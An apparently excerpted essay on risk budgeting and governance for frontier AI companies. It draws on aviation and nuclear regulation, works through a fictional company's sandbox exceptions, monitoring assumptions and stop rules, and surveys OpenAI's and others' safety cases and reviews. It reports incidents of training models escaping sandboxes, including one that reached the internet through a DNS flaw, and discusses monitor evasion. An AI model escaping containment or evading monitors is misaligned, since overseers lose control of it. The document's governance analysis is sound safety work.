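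Campos and colleagues describe one in a billion as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but that limit applies to each failure condition separately. A hundred conditions at the limit would add up to one in 10 million, not counting accidents with other causes. The FAA also warns that its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

The figure of 100 was assumed for convenience, but the FAA has kept the resulting limit because aircraft designed with it, along with other safety rules, have proved acceptably safe in service. This approach works partly because engineers understand the parts and often have failure records for similar equipment. They can usually assess each system separately if the connections between systems are few and simple. The FAA wants them to start from the whole aircraft when the connections are complex. Engineers also look for common causes, such as a fire,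 a burst tyre or a maintenance mistake, that could disable several supposedly independent systems.

Even so, regulators don't rely on calculated probabilities alone. They don't approve a design if a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough to dismiss it. The FAA also does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of errors by flight crews or mechanics.

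AI companies have much less information on which to base the division. A new model may behave differently from the previous one in the same sandbox, so old records are of little use for estimating its risk. Unlike aircraft parts, attackers look for the weakest safeguard and change their methods when it improves. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI model could cause a catastrophe, so a company can't know whether to divide its limit by 100 or by 1,000. Many of its estimates also depend on whether an employee notices a warning or a customer protects a password, and aviation doesn't quantify human errors of this kind. An AI company can copy aviation's arithmetic, but it should keep its shares coarse, hold a large reserve and expect to redo the division whenever its models change substantially.

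### Moving points and using the reserve

Plans change during the year, so directors need a way to move points between teams. Suppose the external deployment team has used 2.7 of its 3 points and wants to make a change that adds 0.5. The model weight protection team has used 0.6 of its 1 point. If its director gives 0.2 points to external deployment, external deployment's limit rises to 3.2 and weight protection's falls to 0.8. The company's total limit stays the same, provided both entries change at the same time.

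Such a transfer can still make the company less safe. The risk estimate for weight protection might rest on years of security testing, while the one for external deployment is mostly guesswork. Replacing well-measured risk with badly measured risk raises the chance that the true total is over the limit. If the company also has a stricter limit for incidents that kill thousands, a transfer can stay within the main limit but exceed the stricter one. Someone outside the two teams should therefore check both totals.

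Unused points expire at the end of the year. The limit applies to each year separately, so being careful one year does not entitle the company to take 20 points of risk in the next.

The reserve mainly protects against estimates that are too low. If the four activities use all 8 of their points and the true risk is 25% higher than estimated, the total is exactly 10, which is the limit. If the company also gives 1 reserve point to a promising new product, an error of about 11% is enough to break the limit. Estimates in this field could be wrong by a factor of ten, which no reserve of this size would cover, so giving it away for routine requests wastes the little protection it offers.

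The fictional company keeps the reserve for discoveries and emergencies. If a team finds that an existing activity carries 0.8 points more risk than it had estimated, the central risk function can cover the difference from the reserve while the team works to reduce the risk. The team must return the points by a set date, because otherwise the reserve would gradually become extra allocation for the teams that had underestimated their risk the most.

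### Two teams, one route to disaster

A thief could take over an employee's account, which the internal deployment team manages, and copy the model weights, which the security team protects. If the chance of a catastrophe by this route is 0.4 points and both teams count all of it, the company records 0.8 points. Overcounting the risk is safer than undercounting it, but it uses up 0.4 points of the budget that another team could have used.

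It is more dangerous if each team assumes that the other has counted the theft, because the company then records none of the risk. Directors who are short of points have an incentive to assume this. Splitting the risk into two halves of 0.2 gives the right total, but neither team sees how serious the whole route is, and the split goes out of date as soon as either team changes something.

So the fictional company gives each route a single owner, who counts the full risk, and lists the other teams whose decisions affect that risk. Here the owner is the security team. If internal deployment wants to give more employees access, it has to ask the security team how much the chance of theft would rise. The change can go ahead only if internal deployment transfers enough points to cover the increase, so the team that wants the benefit gives up its own points. When the two teams disagree about the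 size of the risk, the company uses the higher estimate until they settle it.

### Using the whole budget

Critics of risk budgets worry that teams will use their whole allocation. A director with 1.2 points left in December might approve a change she would otherwise have refused, especially if she expects unused points to reduce next year's allocation. A team that uses up its allocation for no good reason makes people outside the company less safe and gains almost nothing.

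Safety regulators usually answer this with a second duty that applies even below the limit. British law requires employers to reduce risks to workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable. In practice, an employer has to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The FAA imposes a narrower duty on aircraft designers, who must meet the numerical limit and also eliminate, to the extent practical, significant latent failures (dangerous faults that can stay hidden).

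Suppose the fictional company's external deployment team has used 1.8 of its 3 points when an engineer finds a $40,000 improvement to the filter that would remove 0.3 points. The team has to make the improvement even though it is well within its allocation. When the company divided its budget, it was willing to pay $3 million to remove one point from external deployment. At that price, removing 0.3 points is worth $900,000, over twenty times what the improvement costs. For the same reason, the team can't make a change that would add 0.3 points for a $40,000 benefit, however much room it has left.

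The company also has to stop punishing directors for leaving points unused, so it bases next year's allocations on next year's plans and prices, not on how much each team used this year. That removes the reason to use up leftover points in December, although directors may still ask for more than they need, as they do with money.

Enforcing the duty is harder than enforcing the limit. A team that skips a cheap safeguard exceeds no threshold, and its total is the same as if the safeguard had never been possible. People can also disagree about what is "reasonably practicable", particularly when a delay would lose a company its lead over a competitor. The fictional company therefore requires anyone who asks for points to list the safeguards they considered and rejected, with the cost of each and the risk it would have removed.

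## Testing a single change before approval

The head of evaluations at the fictional company wants to test how well a new model writes and repairs software. The model has to download packages for this, but the company requires evaluations to run offline, so she asks for a 30-day exception. Her department, training and evaluation, has used 1.6 of its 2 points, so the exception fits only if it uses no more than 0.4 points.

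### One request from start to finish

She first describes the change in enough detail for a stranger to check it later: the model, the sandbox, the three addresses the sandbox may reach, and the dates. She measures the added risk against the offline sandbox that the company's rules require, not against last month's settings. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, also expects anyone who wants to change a requirement to consider why it exists (*An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, 2018).

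Next she lists the ways the change could lead to a catastrophe. The model might get past the three addresses and attack systems outside the company, or a criminal might plant a malicious package that opens a route to the model's weights. The security team owns every route to the weights, so she asks it about the planted package. The team confirms that the sandbox's machines have no connection to the machines that store the weights, so she only has to assess the risk of the model escaping.

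An escape becomes a catastrophe only if several things go wrong in turn, and each needs a probability estimate. The estimators think the true figures are unlikely to exceed the high estimates below.

| | Best guess | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets past the approved addresses during a year of access | 1% | 3% |
| Monitoring fails to stop it in time | 10% | 20% |
| The escape then causes a catastrophe | 1% | 2% |
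| All three, per year | 0.001% (0.1 points) | 0.012% (1.2 points) |

Each high estimate is only two or three times the best guess, but multiplied together they give a result twelve times as large.

The request also lists the safeguards involved. The connection weakens the sandbox, and the estimate relies on monitoring. Suppose the infrastructure team starts reading only one record in five, and each escape shows up in just one record. Monitoring would then catch 16% of escapes instead of 80%, and the high estimate would rise from 1.2 points a year to about 5.

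She then looks for offsets, meaning reductions in risk that come with the change. In her first draft, the sandbox could send data as well as receive it, and the high estimate for an escape was 5%, or 2 points a year. Adding a gateway that allows only downloads lowered the estimate to 3%, or 1.2 points a year. The company counts the offset because the gateway acts on the same route to disaster and will be running before the connection opens.

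For 30 days, the exception costs

1.2 points × 30/365 ≈ 0.1 points,

which fits into the remaining 0.4. Her director approves it on the condition that monitoring reads every record from this sandbox. The gateway closes the connection after 30 days unless someone renews the exception, and the approval lapses early if the company trains the model further. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, attach a similar condition to a sample case for releasing a model. Their case leaves room for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, and for some extra training. Once the model has gone beyond that, the developer has to write a new case.

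The company then enters the exception in its *risk ledger*, the record of accepted risks, with its estimated size, owner, assumptions and expiry date.

### Who should make the estimate

The head of evaluations knows the sandbox best, but she also wants her test to go ahead, and a low risk estimate helps her. The fictional company therefore has her write the description and collect the evidence, while people outside her department estimate the probabilities. They each write down their figures before seeing hers or each other's, because people tend to adjust their guesses towards a number they have already seen. Then they meet, explain their reasons and revise their figures.

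Buhl and colleagues describe a similar division of work for high-stakes decisions about AI systems. The developer argues that the system is safe, someone independent reviews the argument, and the decision-makers see both the argument and the review. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The NRC likewise requires the company that runs a plant to justify its methods and data, and NRC staff then reach an independent judgement.

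*Expert elicitation*, the structured collection of probability judgements from people with relevant knowledge, works better with narrow questions. Few people can usefully estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe from a test environment, but a sandbox engineer can say something about how often a model might get past three approved addresses. The monitoring team can also plant twenty fake escapes and count how many go undetected. If three do, the miss rate is 15%, and the 10% and 20% in the table look reasonable.

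Real incidents also help. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, a model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access on 20 September by exploiting a flaw in the settings of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Anyone who had put the chance of such an escape near zero would have had to revise that estimate. But the last probability in the table, the chance that an escape causes a catastrophe, remains an opinion because no test or incident record can supply it. The company records who gave that opinion and why.

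The estimators still have to agree on which figure to charge. NRC starts with the mean. If the estimators give a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1 points a year and a 10% chance that it is 1.2, the mean is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.21 points a year.

The mean is the right figure if the estimators judge their own uncertainty well. Nobody can check this for catastrophes, and because the same few people estimate most changes, a habit of optimism would affect the whole ledger. The fictional company therefore charges the high estimate, 1.2 points. This uses up the budget almost six times as fast as charging the mean and will sometimes block a change worth making, but it also gives teams a reason to look for better evidence. If the head of evaluations could show that the chance of an escape was at most 1%, her high estimate would fall to 0.4 points a year.

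NRC also expects operators to check whether the change would still be acceptable under reasonable alternatives to their main assumptions. This check would have shown how much the network exception depends on monitoring, but it doesn't help with routes to disaster that nobody has listed. NRC considers it difficult, if not impossible, to tell how much risk an analysis has left out, and accepts that analysts cannot yet calculate how a plant's organisation affects its safety. AI companies have far less experience to draw on than nuclear operators, so their lists of such routes probably have larger gaps.

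Outsiders can check some of the assumptions that many requests share. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI is giving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to unfinished models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will examine, among other claims, whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to work against its developers. If they couldn't, every approval that relied on monitoring would need a new estimate. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of firms but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

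### The American rule for nuclear plants

The nuclear regulator's Regulatory Guide 1.174 is the closest existing model for judging a single change against total risk. It covers changes to a licensed plant's design or operation that need the regulator's approval. Operators may use other methods if they can justify them.

The guide uses two measures. *Core damage frequency* is the expected number of accidents per year that damage a reactor's core. *Large early release frequency* counts only accidents that quickly release radioactive material, before emergency measures outside the plant can protect people. The bands for core damage are:

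| Increase per reactor per year | How NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, normally without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

For large early releases, every figure is ten times lower, and a change has to satisfy both sets of limits.

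Suppose two plants each propose a change that would add 4 in a million to their core damage frequency. The first plant's total is 30 in a million, so the NRC would consider its request. The second plant's total is 200 in a million, twice the limit of 100 in a million, so the NRC would not consider the same request until the operator had reduced the total. If the second plant proposed a version that added only 0.5 in a million, the NRC could consider it, but would want the operator to focus on reducing the plant's risk.

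Small changes in the bottom band can add up. A hundred changes, each just below 1 in a million, would together add almost 1 in 10,000, and none of them would normally require a calculation of the total. According to NRC (1997), an early draft of the rule required both the increases "and their cumulative effect" to be small. Under the 2018 guide, decision-makers should still track the cumulative effect, and operators have to account for past changes in their risk models. The fictional company limits the accumulation more bluntly by deducting every change, however small, from an allocation.

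Even a change that increases risk only slightly must meet further conditions before approval. The operator must comply with other regulations or ask for an exemption, keep sufficient safety margins and several layers of protection, and monitor the effects of the change. The NRC is also wary of operators who weaken equipment and rely on procedures or staff to compensate. An AI company does something similar when it opens a sandbox and promises to have someone monitor the logs.

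NRC treats its numerical boundaries as approximate. Its reviewers look harder at requests near a boundary, and an operator can argue that a change just above one deserves approval. But an operator that approves its own changes must treat the guidelines as not met if its figures exceed them, although it can still take the case to NRC. It seems sensible for an AI company to copy this distinction, since the people who want a change are poorly placed to decide that a limit is only approximate.

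The NRC could have allowed larger increases, but it chose a restrictive policy because of uncertainty and because new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. Both reasons apply more strongly to AI.

### How much each level may approve

The fictional company sets its own bands by the number of points a change would use:

| Points | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | The team, through its director |
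| Above 0.5, up to 1 | The central safety group |
| Above 1 | Executives, who notify the board |

The central safety group is the central risk function that also manages the reserve. At every level, the change must also fit within the allocation. The training and evaluation team has 0.3 points left after its network exception, so its director can't approve a 0.4-point change, even though her authority goes up to 0.5. Before the executives could approve 1.2 points for her department, they would have to find another activity whose managers were willing to transfer the difference.

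These bands are looser than the nuclear ones. A team alone can approve a twentieth of the company's limit, whereas the lowest nuclear band ends at a hundredth of the guideline for a plant's total. The nuclear regulator normally doesn't consider increases above a tenth of that guideline, but the fictional company's executives can approve changes that start at a tenth of its limit. With nuclear proportions, a director could approve only 0.1 points, and all twenty of the half-point changes would have gone to the central safety group. That might be right for a company with few changes, but a busy group could end up approving nearly everything, like the change boards at British financial firms, which approved more than 90% of major changes.

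The company could instead make the bands depend on its total risk, as the nuclear rule does. For example, directors might keep their authority to approve changes of up to 0.5 points while the company's total was below 6, but only up to 0.1 points once it reached 6. The central safety group would then see more decisions when there was less room for mistakes.

### One change filed as three

A product manager wants to loosen the filter for security firms whose identity the company has checked. These firms could then ask about known software flaws, get working attack code and send thousands of automated requests an hour. Together, these permissions would use 1.2 points, so the executives would have to approve them and notify the board.

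She files three requests instead, one for each permission, at 0.4 points each. Each is below 0.5, and her director approves all three that afternoon. External deployment has enough points left, and the ledger shows 1.2 points used, as it would have for a single request. Splitting the change doesn't break the company's limit, but it bypasses the people who were supposed to ask whether the change was worth using more than a tenth of that limit.

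Adding up the separate risk estimates can also give the wrong total. Estimators might assess working attack code assuming that customers can send only a few requests, and assess automation assuming that the model won't write attack code. They would then miss the danger of allowing both. The three permissions together might carry 2 points of risk.

The product manager may not have been trying to avoid anyone. Engineers often divide large changes into small steps because they are easier to check and reverse. DORA's software research supports this practice. So the fictional company lets her introduce the three permissions one at a time but treats them as one decision.

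To recognise related changes, the fictional company adapts the criteria that NRC uses for combined requests. NRC's guidance treats changes as related if they affect the same system or activity, contribute to the same kind of accident, or are of the same type. The company looks back over 12 months for changes that weaken the same safeguard or serve the same project, and the sum of their points determines who approves. If the product manager files her requests a month apart, her director can approve the first, at 0.4 points. The second brings the sum to 0.8 and goes to the central safety group, and the third brings it to 1.2 and goes to the executives. Each time, the estimators reassess all the related changes together.

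A broader definition would be unworkable because almost every change at the company relies on monitoring. If that alone made changes related, nearly every request would soon reach the executives.

Teams can also combine changes to make a risk look smaller. Suppose the product manager files the looser filter, which adds 1.2 points, together with better protection against stolen employee accounts, which removes 0.8. The net increase is 0.4 points, so her director could approve it. NRC allows combined requests, but if any part increases risk, the operator has to estimate each part separately. The operator also can't use a reduction in the risk from unlikely events, such as earthquakes, to offset an increase in the risk from likelier ones. The fictional company uses the 1.2-point increase to decide who approves, and counts the 0.8-point reduction only once the better protection is working. If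 someone later wants to remove that protection, the company reviews the filter again. NRC similarly expects an operator who alters part of an approved package to check whether the rest is still acceptable.

### What an exception costs

The network exception used 0.1 points of the risk budget because it lasted 30 days. If the head of evaluations renews it all year, it will use 1.2 points. Each renewal looks as harmless as the original request, and her director can approve each one without asking anyone because it uses only 0.1 points. After twelve months, the director would have approved more risk than the central safety group is allowed to accept.

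The company therefore adds each renewal to the periods before it. The director can approve five 30-day periods, which come to about 0.5 points. The sixth needs approval from the central safety group, and the eleventh from the executives. At each renewal, the head of evaluations also has to explain why the test still needs the connection. If every new model will need it, she should ask for a permanent change and have the company build a safer way to supply packages.

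Deducting a fixed amount from the risk budget for each day is accurate only if the risk builds up evenly over time. If the risk comes from the test runs, and she plans forty runs however long the connection stays open, fitting them into 30 days doesn't reduce it. The estimators then have to deduct an amount for each run instead.

A very short exception can also be dangerous while using little of the risk budget. Access that carries risk at a rate of 120 points a year uses only 0.33 points in one day, so by that measure a director could approve it. But during that day, the company would be taking on risk at twelve times the rate its yearly limit allows. The NRC requires operators to justify entering a new temporary condition, however brief, and to show that the layers of protection remain adequate. At the fictional company, any exception with a rate above 10 points a year goes to the central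 safety group, even if it lasts an hour.

### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI has begun to require written safety arguments before some of its work can continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A company can also write one for a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI describes a full safety case as "an aspirational north star" for this documentation.

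Under the guidelines, The Indian Express reports, developers should track whether a model recognises that someone is testing it, and set thresholds that block the run. They should attack their own sandboxes using model versions saved during advanced training runs, and keep unalterable records of what the model does. Live monitoring should be able to pause a run before it causes harm. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them some reason not to underestimate the risk.

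The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The reviews that OpenAI described in November, one before each wider stage of use, also cover deployment. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, and now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. IT之家 reports that once employees start using a model, it can reach more of the internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI then depends more on the model's own behaviour and on controls around it.

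The reviews therefore come when a model's access grows most. Smaller changes made between reviews can go unreviewed. For example, when a product manager loosens a filter six months after release, the model doesn't move to a new stage.

None of these requirements tests the total risk from separate decisions. The safety case covers one training run, and each stage review covers one model. OpenAI's reviewers ask about combined protections, but only those on a single model. A reviewer could correctly find each of ten models acceptable and still not know whether the company should run all ten.

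A numerical limit in each safety case would not change this alone. Buhl and colleagues' sample case uses a limit of 1 in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. That is 0.001 points, 500 times less than a director at the fictional company can approve, and it covers a larger harm. But the limit applies to only one system, so the total permitted risk would still grow with every release.

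To connect safety cases to a shared budget, a company would need a risk estimate for each case, all in the same unit, and a list of the work each case covers. OpenAI has part of that list. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that researchers must link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. Each job gets an identification number, and a central system checks the job's authorisation whenever the job requests output from a model. The system covers research, and OpenAI runs its public models on separate infrastructure, so a company-wide total would need records from both.

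## Who may approve, escalate and stop

The fictional company's approval bands specify whose signature a product manager needs, but not what happens if the central safety group never replies, whether an executive can overrule its refusal, or who may shut down a test outside working hours. A company has to settle these questions in advance, because the people handling an urgent case will each have a reason to prefer a different answer.

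### Six roles

The fictional company assigns the work like this:

| Role | Who holds it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | The director of an activity | Proposes changes, approves those up to 0.5 points and answers for the results |
| Independent challenger | Estimators from other departments | Estimate the risk and look for what the owner missed |
| Central body | The central safety group | Keeps the total and approves changes above 0.5 and up to 1 point |
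| Executive decision-maker | The chief executive and senior managers | Approve larger changes and settle disputes |
| Board oversight | The company's board | Sets the 10-point limit and checks that executives keep to it |
| Internal audit | A small team that reports to the board | Looks for approvals that broke the rules |

Once the central safety group has approved a 0.8-point change, it has a reason to defend the estimate behind that change, and it also keeps the total that includes the estimate. The estimators therefore don't report to the group, and internal audit checks the group's approvals as well as everyone else's.

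The European Union's Code of Practice divides responsibility in a similar way. It suggests that signatories give oversight to a board committee or another independent body, and ownership of the risk to executives such as the head of research. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work, and someone like the head of internal audit provides assurance that it is adequate. The monitoring executive is not supposed to also run research or product development. The Code does not include the task of adding up different teams' approvals, so a company could fill all these posts and still have nobody who does it.

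OpenAI assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for decisions about releasing models.

### Advice or veto

Under that framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI states that its leaders can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". The leaders also appoint the group's members and chair for one-year terms, which they can renew.

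This arrangement makes one identifiable person answerable for the decision and prevents a committee from delaying an urgent fix by failing to agree. A committee with a veto may also refuse too much, since people will blame it for an accident but rarely thank it for a useful product. But advisers who depend on the chief executive for reappointment may soften their advice, and a chief executive under pressure to release a model can ignore even blunt advice.

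The board is the remaining check. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that OpenAI made this committee independent and gave it the power to delay releases until they meet safety criteria. That power is a veto, but the committee can use it only on decisions it hears about. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, but it did not promise either.

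The fictional company's central safety group can veto changes. If the group objects to a 0.4-point change, the director can't go ahead on her own authority. An executive can overrule the group, but must give reasons in writing and send a copy to the board. No executive can overrule the group when it reports that a change would push the total above the board's limit.

The board then reads the overrulings together once a quarter. It learns very little from the fact that executives have overruled the group twelve times and nothing bad has happened, since catastrophes are rare either way. It would learn more if all twelve overrulings favoured the same product.

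### One signature or two

A second signature helps only if the second person really looks. Suppose a director misses one bad change in five. If a second reviewer is equally good and works independently, together they miss

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of bad changes. If the second reviewer signs half of the requests without reading them, they miss

0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12%.

If she always trusts the director, together they miss 20%, the same as the director alone. Each may also be less careful because the other is there.

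AI companies use approval by more than one person where someone acting alone could quickly do a lot of damage. OpenAI calls for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure. In 2024, Anthropic planned to require authorisation from more than one person for privileged access to model weights.

Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under version 2.2 of that policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. The officer also received reports that the company had broken the policy and had to pass serious cases to the board. The post is a rare example of a named official having written authority over these decisions. However, Jared Kaplan was already chief science officer when he took the post in 2024, so the same person had to advance the research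 and help decide whether it was safe enough.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is less involved in the company's daily work. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the company's choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. These powers don't allow it to stop a training run.

Other developers' published arrangements are less detailed. Under its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind submits its response to a dangerous capability to internal councils, including its AGI Safety Council, for approval. Microsoft's 2025 framework leaves the final decision to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. These documents show roughly how senior the decision-makers are, but not what happens when they disagree.

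For training runs, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines go further and name the managers who could each veto a safety case: the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes aren't all held at one level of management. He has a point, because three senior managers who want the same model finished by the same date are not independent reviewers. In the worst case, their signatures are closer to the 20% in the example than to the 4%.

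### When nobody answers

At the fictional company, a request is not approved until the central safety group says yes. If requests were approved automatically after five days without a reply, the group would approve the most in the weeks when it checked the least. Because the group could otherwise block a proposal by not replying, a request unanswered after five working days goes to an executive, who has to decide. For a change that only reduces risk, such as closing a network connection, the team acts first and tells the group afterwards.

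OpenAI's leaders can go ahead with a release even if the Safety Advisory Group hasn't responded. Research jobs, however, depend on Control Room, the system that authorises them. Raj reports that if Control Room becomes unavailable, every job it covers loses access to model output. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this already applied to research on frontier models in November and was due to cover other research within days.

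When the default is to refuse, one faulty server can stop a whole department's work. But a research job can usually start again in an hour, so it makes sense to accept these interruptions for jobs and to use a slower, human process for proposals.

### Review by questionnaire at Meta

Meta has moved towards letting product teams clear more of their own changes. NPR reported in May 2025, from internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Previously, human reviewers had to clear new features before release. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision from an AI system, along with requirements the team must confirm it has met. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts still handled new and complex issues.

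These reviews mostly concern privacy and harm to users rather than catastrophes, but the method would suit any company that makes thousands of small changes. Meta's reply is partly reasonable, because a human who spends three minutes on a routine change adds little, as the British banks' experience suggests.

Sorting changes by risk is the weak point, because the team that wants the release also describes the feature. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 changes a year, automates 900 and wrongly sorts 1% of those as low-risk. Nine risky changes then go out each year without human review. The company could reduce this number by having people re-examine a random sample of the automated approvals. An automated reviewer with access to the risk ledger could, however, compare each request with every approval already in force, which few committees can do.

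### What twelve companies have written down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from established risk management. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve would score 54%.

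| | Median score | Best practice among the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, which covers who decides and who checks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods of analysing AI risk still have to be invented. If so, companies could improve governance soonest, because they can appoint an auditor without waiting for new scientific methods.

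Seven of the twelve companies' written policies scored zero on involving internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on the risk officer criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, scored 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Most of the policies also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto.

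The scores measure written commitments, so a company with a strict but unpublished process would score badly. The benchmark comes from Campos and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, so a company that disagrees with their idea of good risk management would score low for that reason alone. The comparison also predates Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite and OpenAI's changes that summer. The findings on audit and risk officers are harder to dispute than the percentages, because a reader can check whether a policy mentions them.

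The law may give companies a reason to stay vague about who decides. Under California's SB 53, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A company that writes "the head of safety can veto any release" has therefore created a rule it could be fined for breaking. A regulator could remove the advantage of being vague by requiring every developer to name the person who decides.

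### Who sees the total at OpenAI

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks across subjects, at the end of July. It said the company had given the team's work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI disputed this on 18 August. A spokesperson told the technology site TNW that the team still existed and that the leaders for each subject all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

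Both sides describe much the same division of work but disagree about whether to call it a team. The division was not entirely new. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had already spread preparedness work across several teams and put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group.

Specialists who sit next to the engineers will often understand a change better than a separate department would, as TNW acknowledges. But when one change adds a little to several kinds of risk, each specialist may correctly call their part small, so somebody has to add up the parts. Jain could do it, since the specialists report to her, but she would need estimates in a common unit, and OpenAI has not described any.

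aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* reports that a reorganisation in July put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. Disputes between a safety team and a research team therefore go to Glaese, who is responsible for both. She may settle them well and quickly. Under the EU Code's suggested split of responsibilities, she could own the risk, but another executive would have to monitor it.

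### Stopping without permission

Stopping work should need less authority than starting it, because a mistaken stop usually costs far less than a mistaken delay. Suppose that halting a training run for an hour costs the fictional company $50,000 in idle computers, and that a real escape would do another $20 million of damage in that hour. Halting is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds

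$50,000 ÷ $20,000,000 = 0.25%,

or 1 in 400. An engineer on the night shift can't reach a director and debate the evidence in time, so any employee may stop any experiment, and nobody can punish her for an honest false alarm. Restarting is harder. Someone who does not run the experiment has to confirm what happened, and if the incident shows that the original estimate was too low, the change needs approval again at its new size.

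OpenAI adopted a rule in August 2026 that favours stopping when there is doubt. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research staff investigate. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

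On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that someone halted the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the August rule applied to this alert, the run went on for roughly two hours too long.

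Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, cuts off a job's access to model output within 35 seconds of an instruction, though the rest of the job's software may keep running. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that a researcher or a monitoring system can give that instruction. This helps when an automatic stop fails, but not when staff are unsure whether to stop a job. In September, that uncertainty may have caused more delay than the machinery did. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often anyone has used the system or how many of the stops were false alarms. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether people stop jobs too rarely, or so often that colleagues have begun to ignore the stops.

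### Three decisions in 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that it was still holding back its largest planned run. It cited the July attack on Hugging Face and the possibility that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the two-week pause to late July. OpenAI did not reach its finding about Astra until 7 August, so it is likely that the attack started the pause and the finding kept some of the work on hold.

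The pause affected teams that had done nothing wrong. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI blocked categories of research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, then assessed them individually before letting them resume. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to the secured systems first. No single team could have made that choice, since each would have put its own work first. Glaese told reporters that teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

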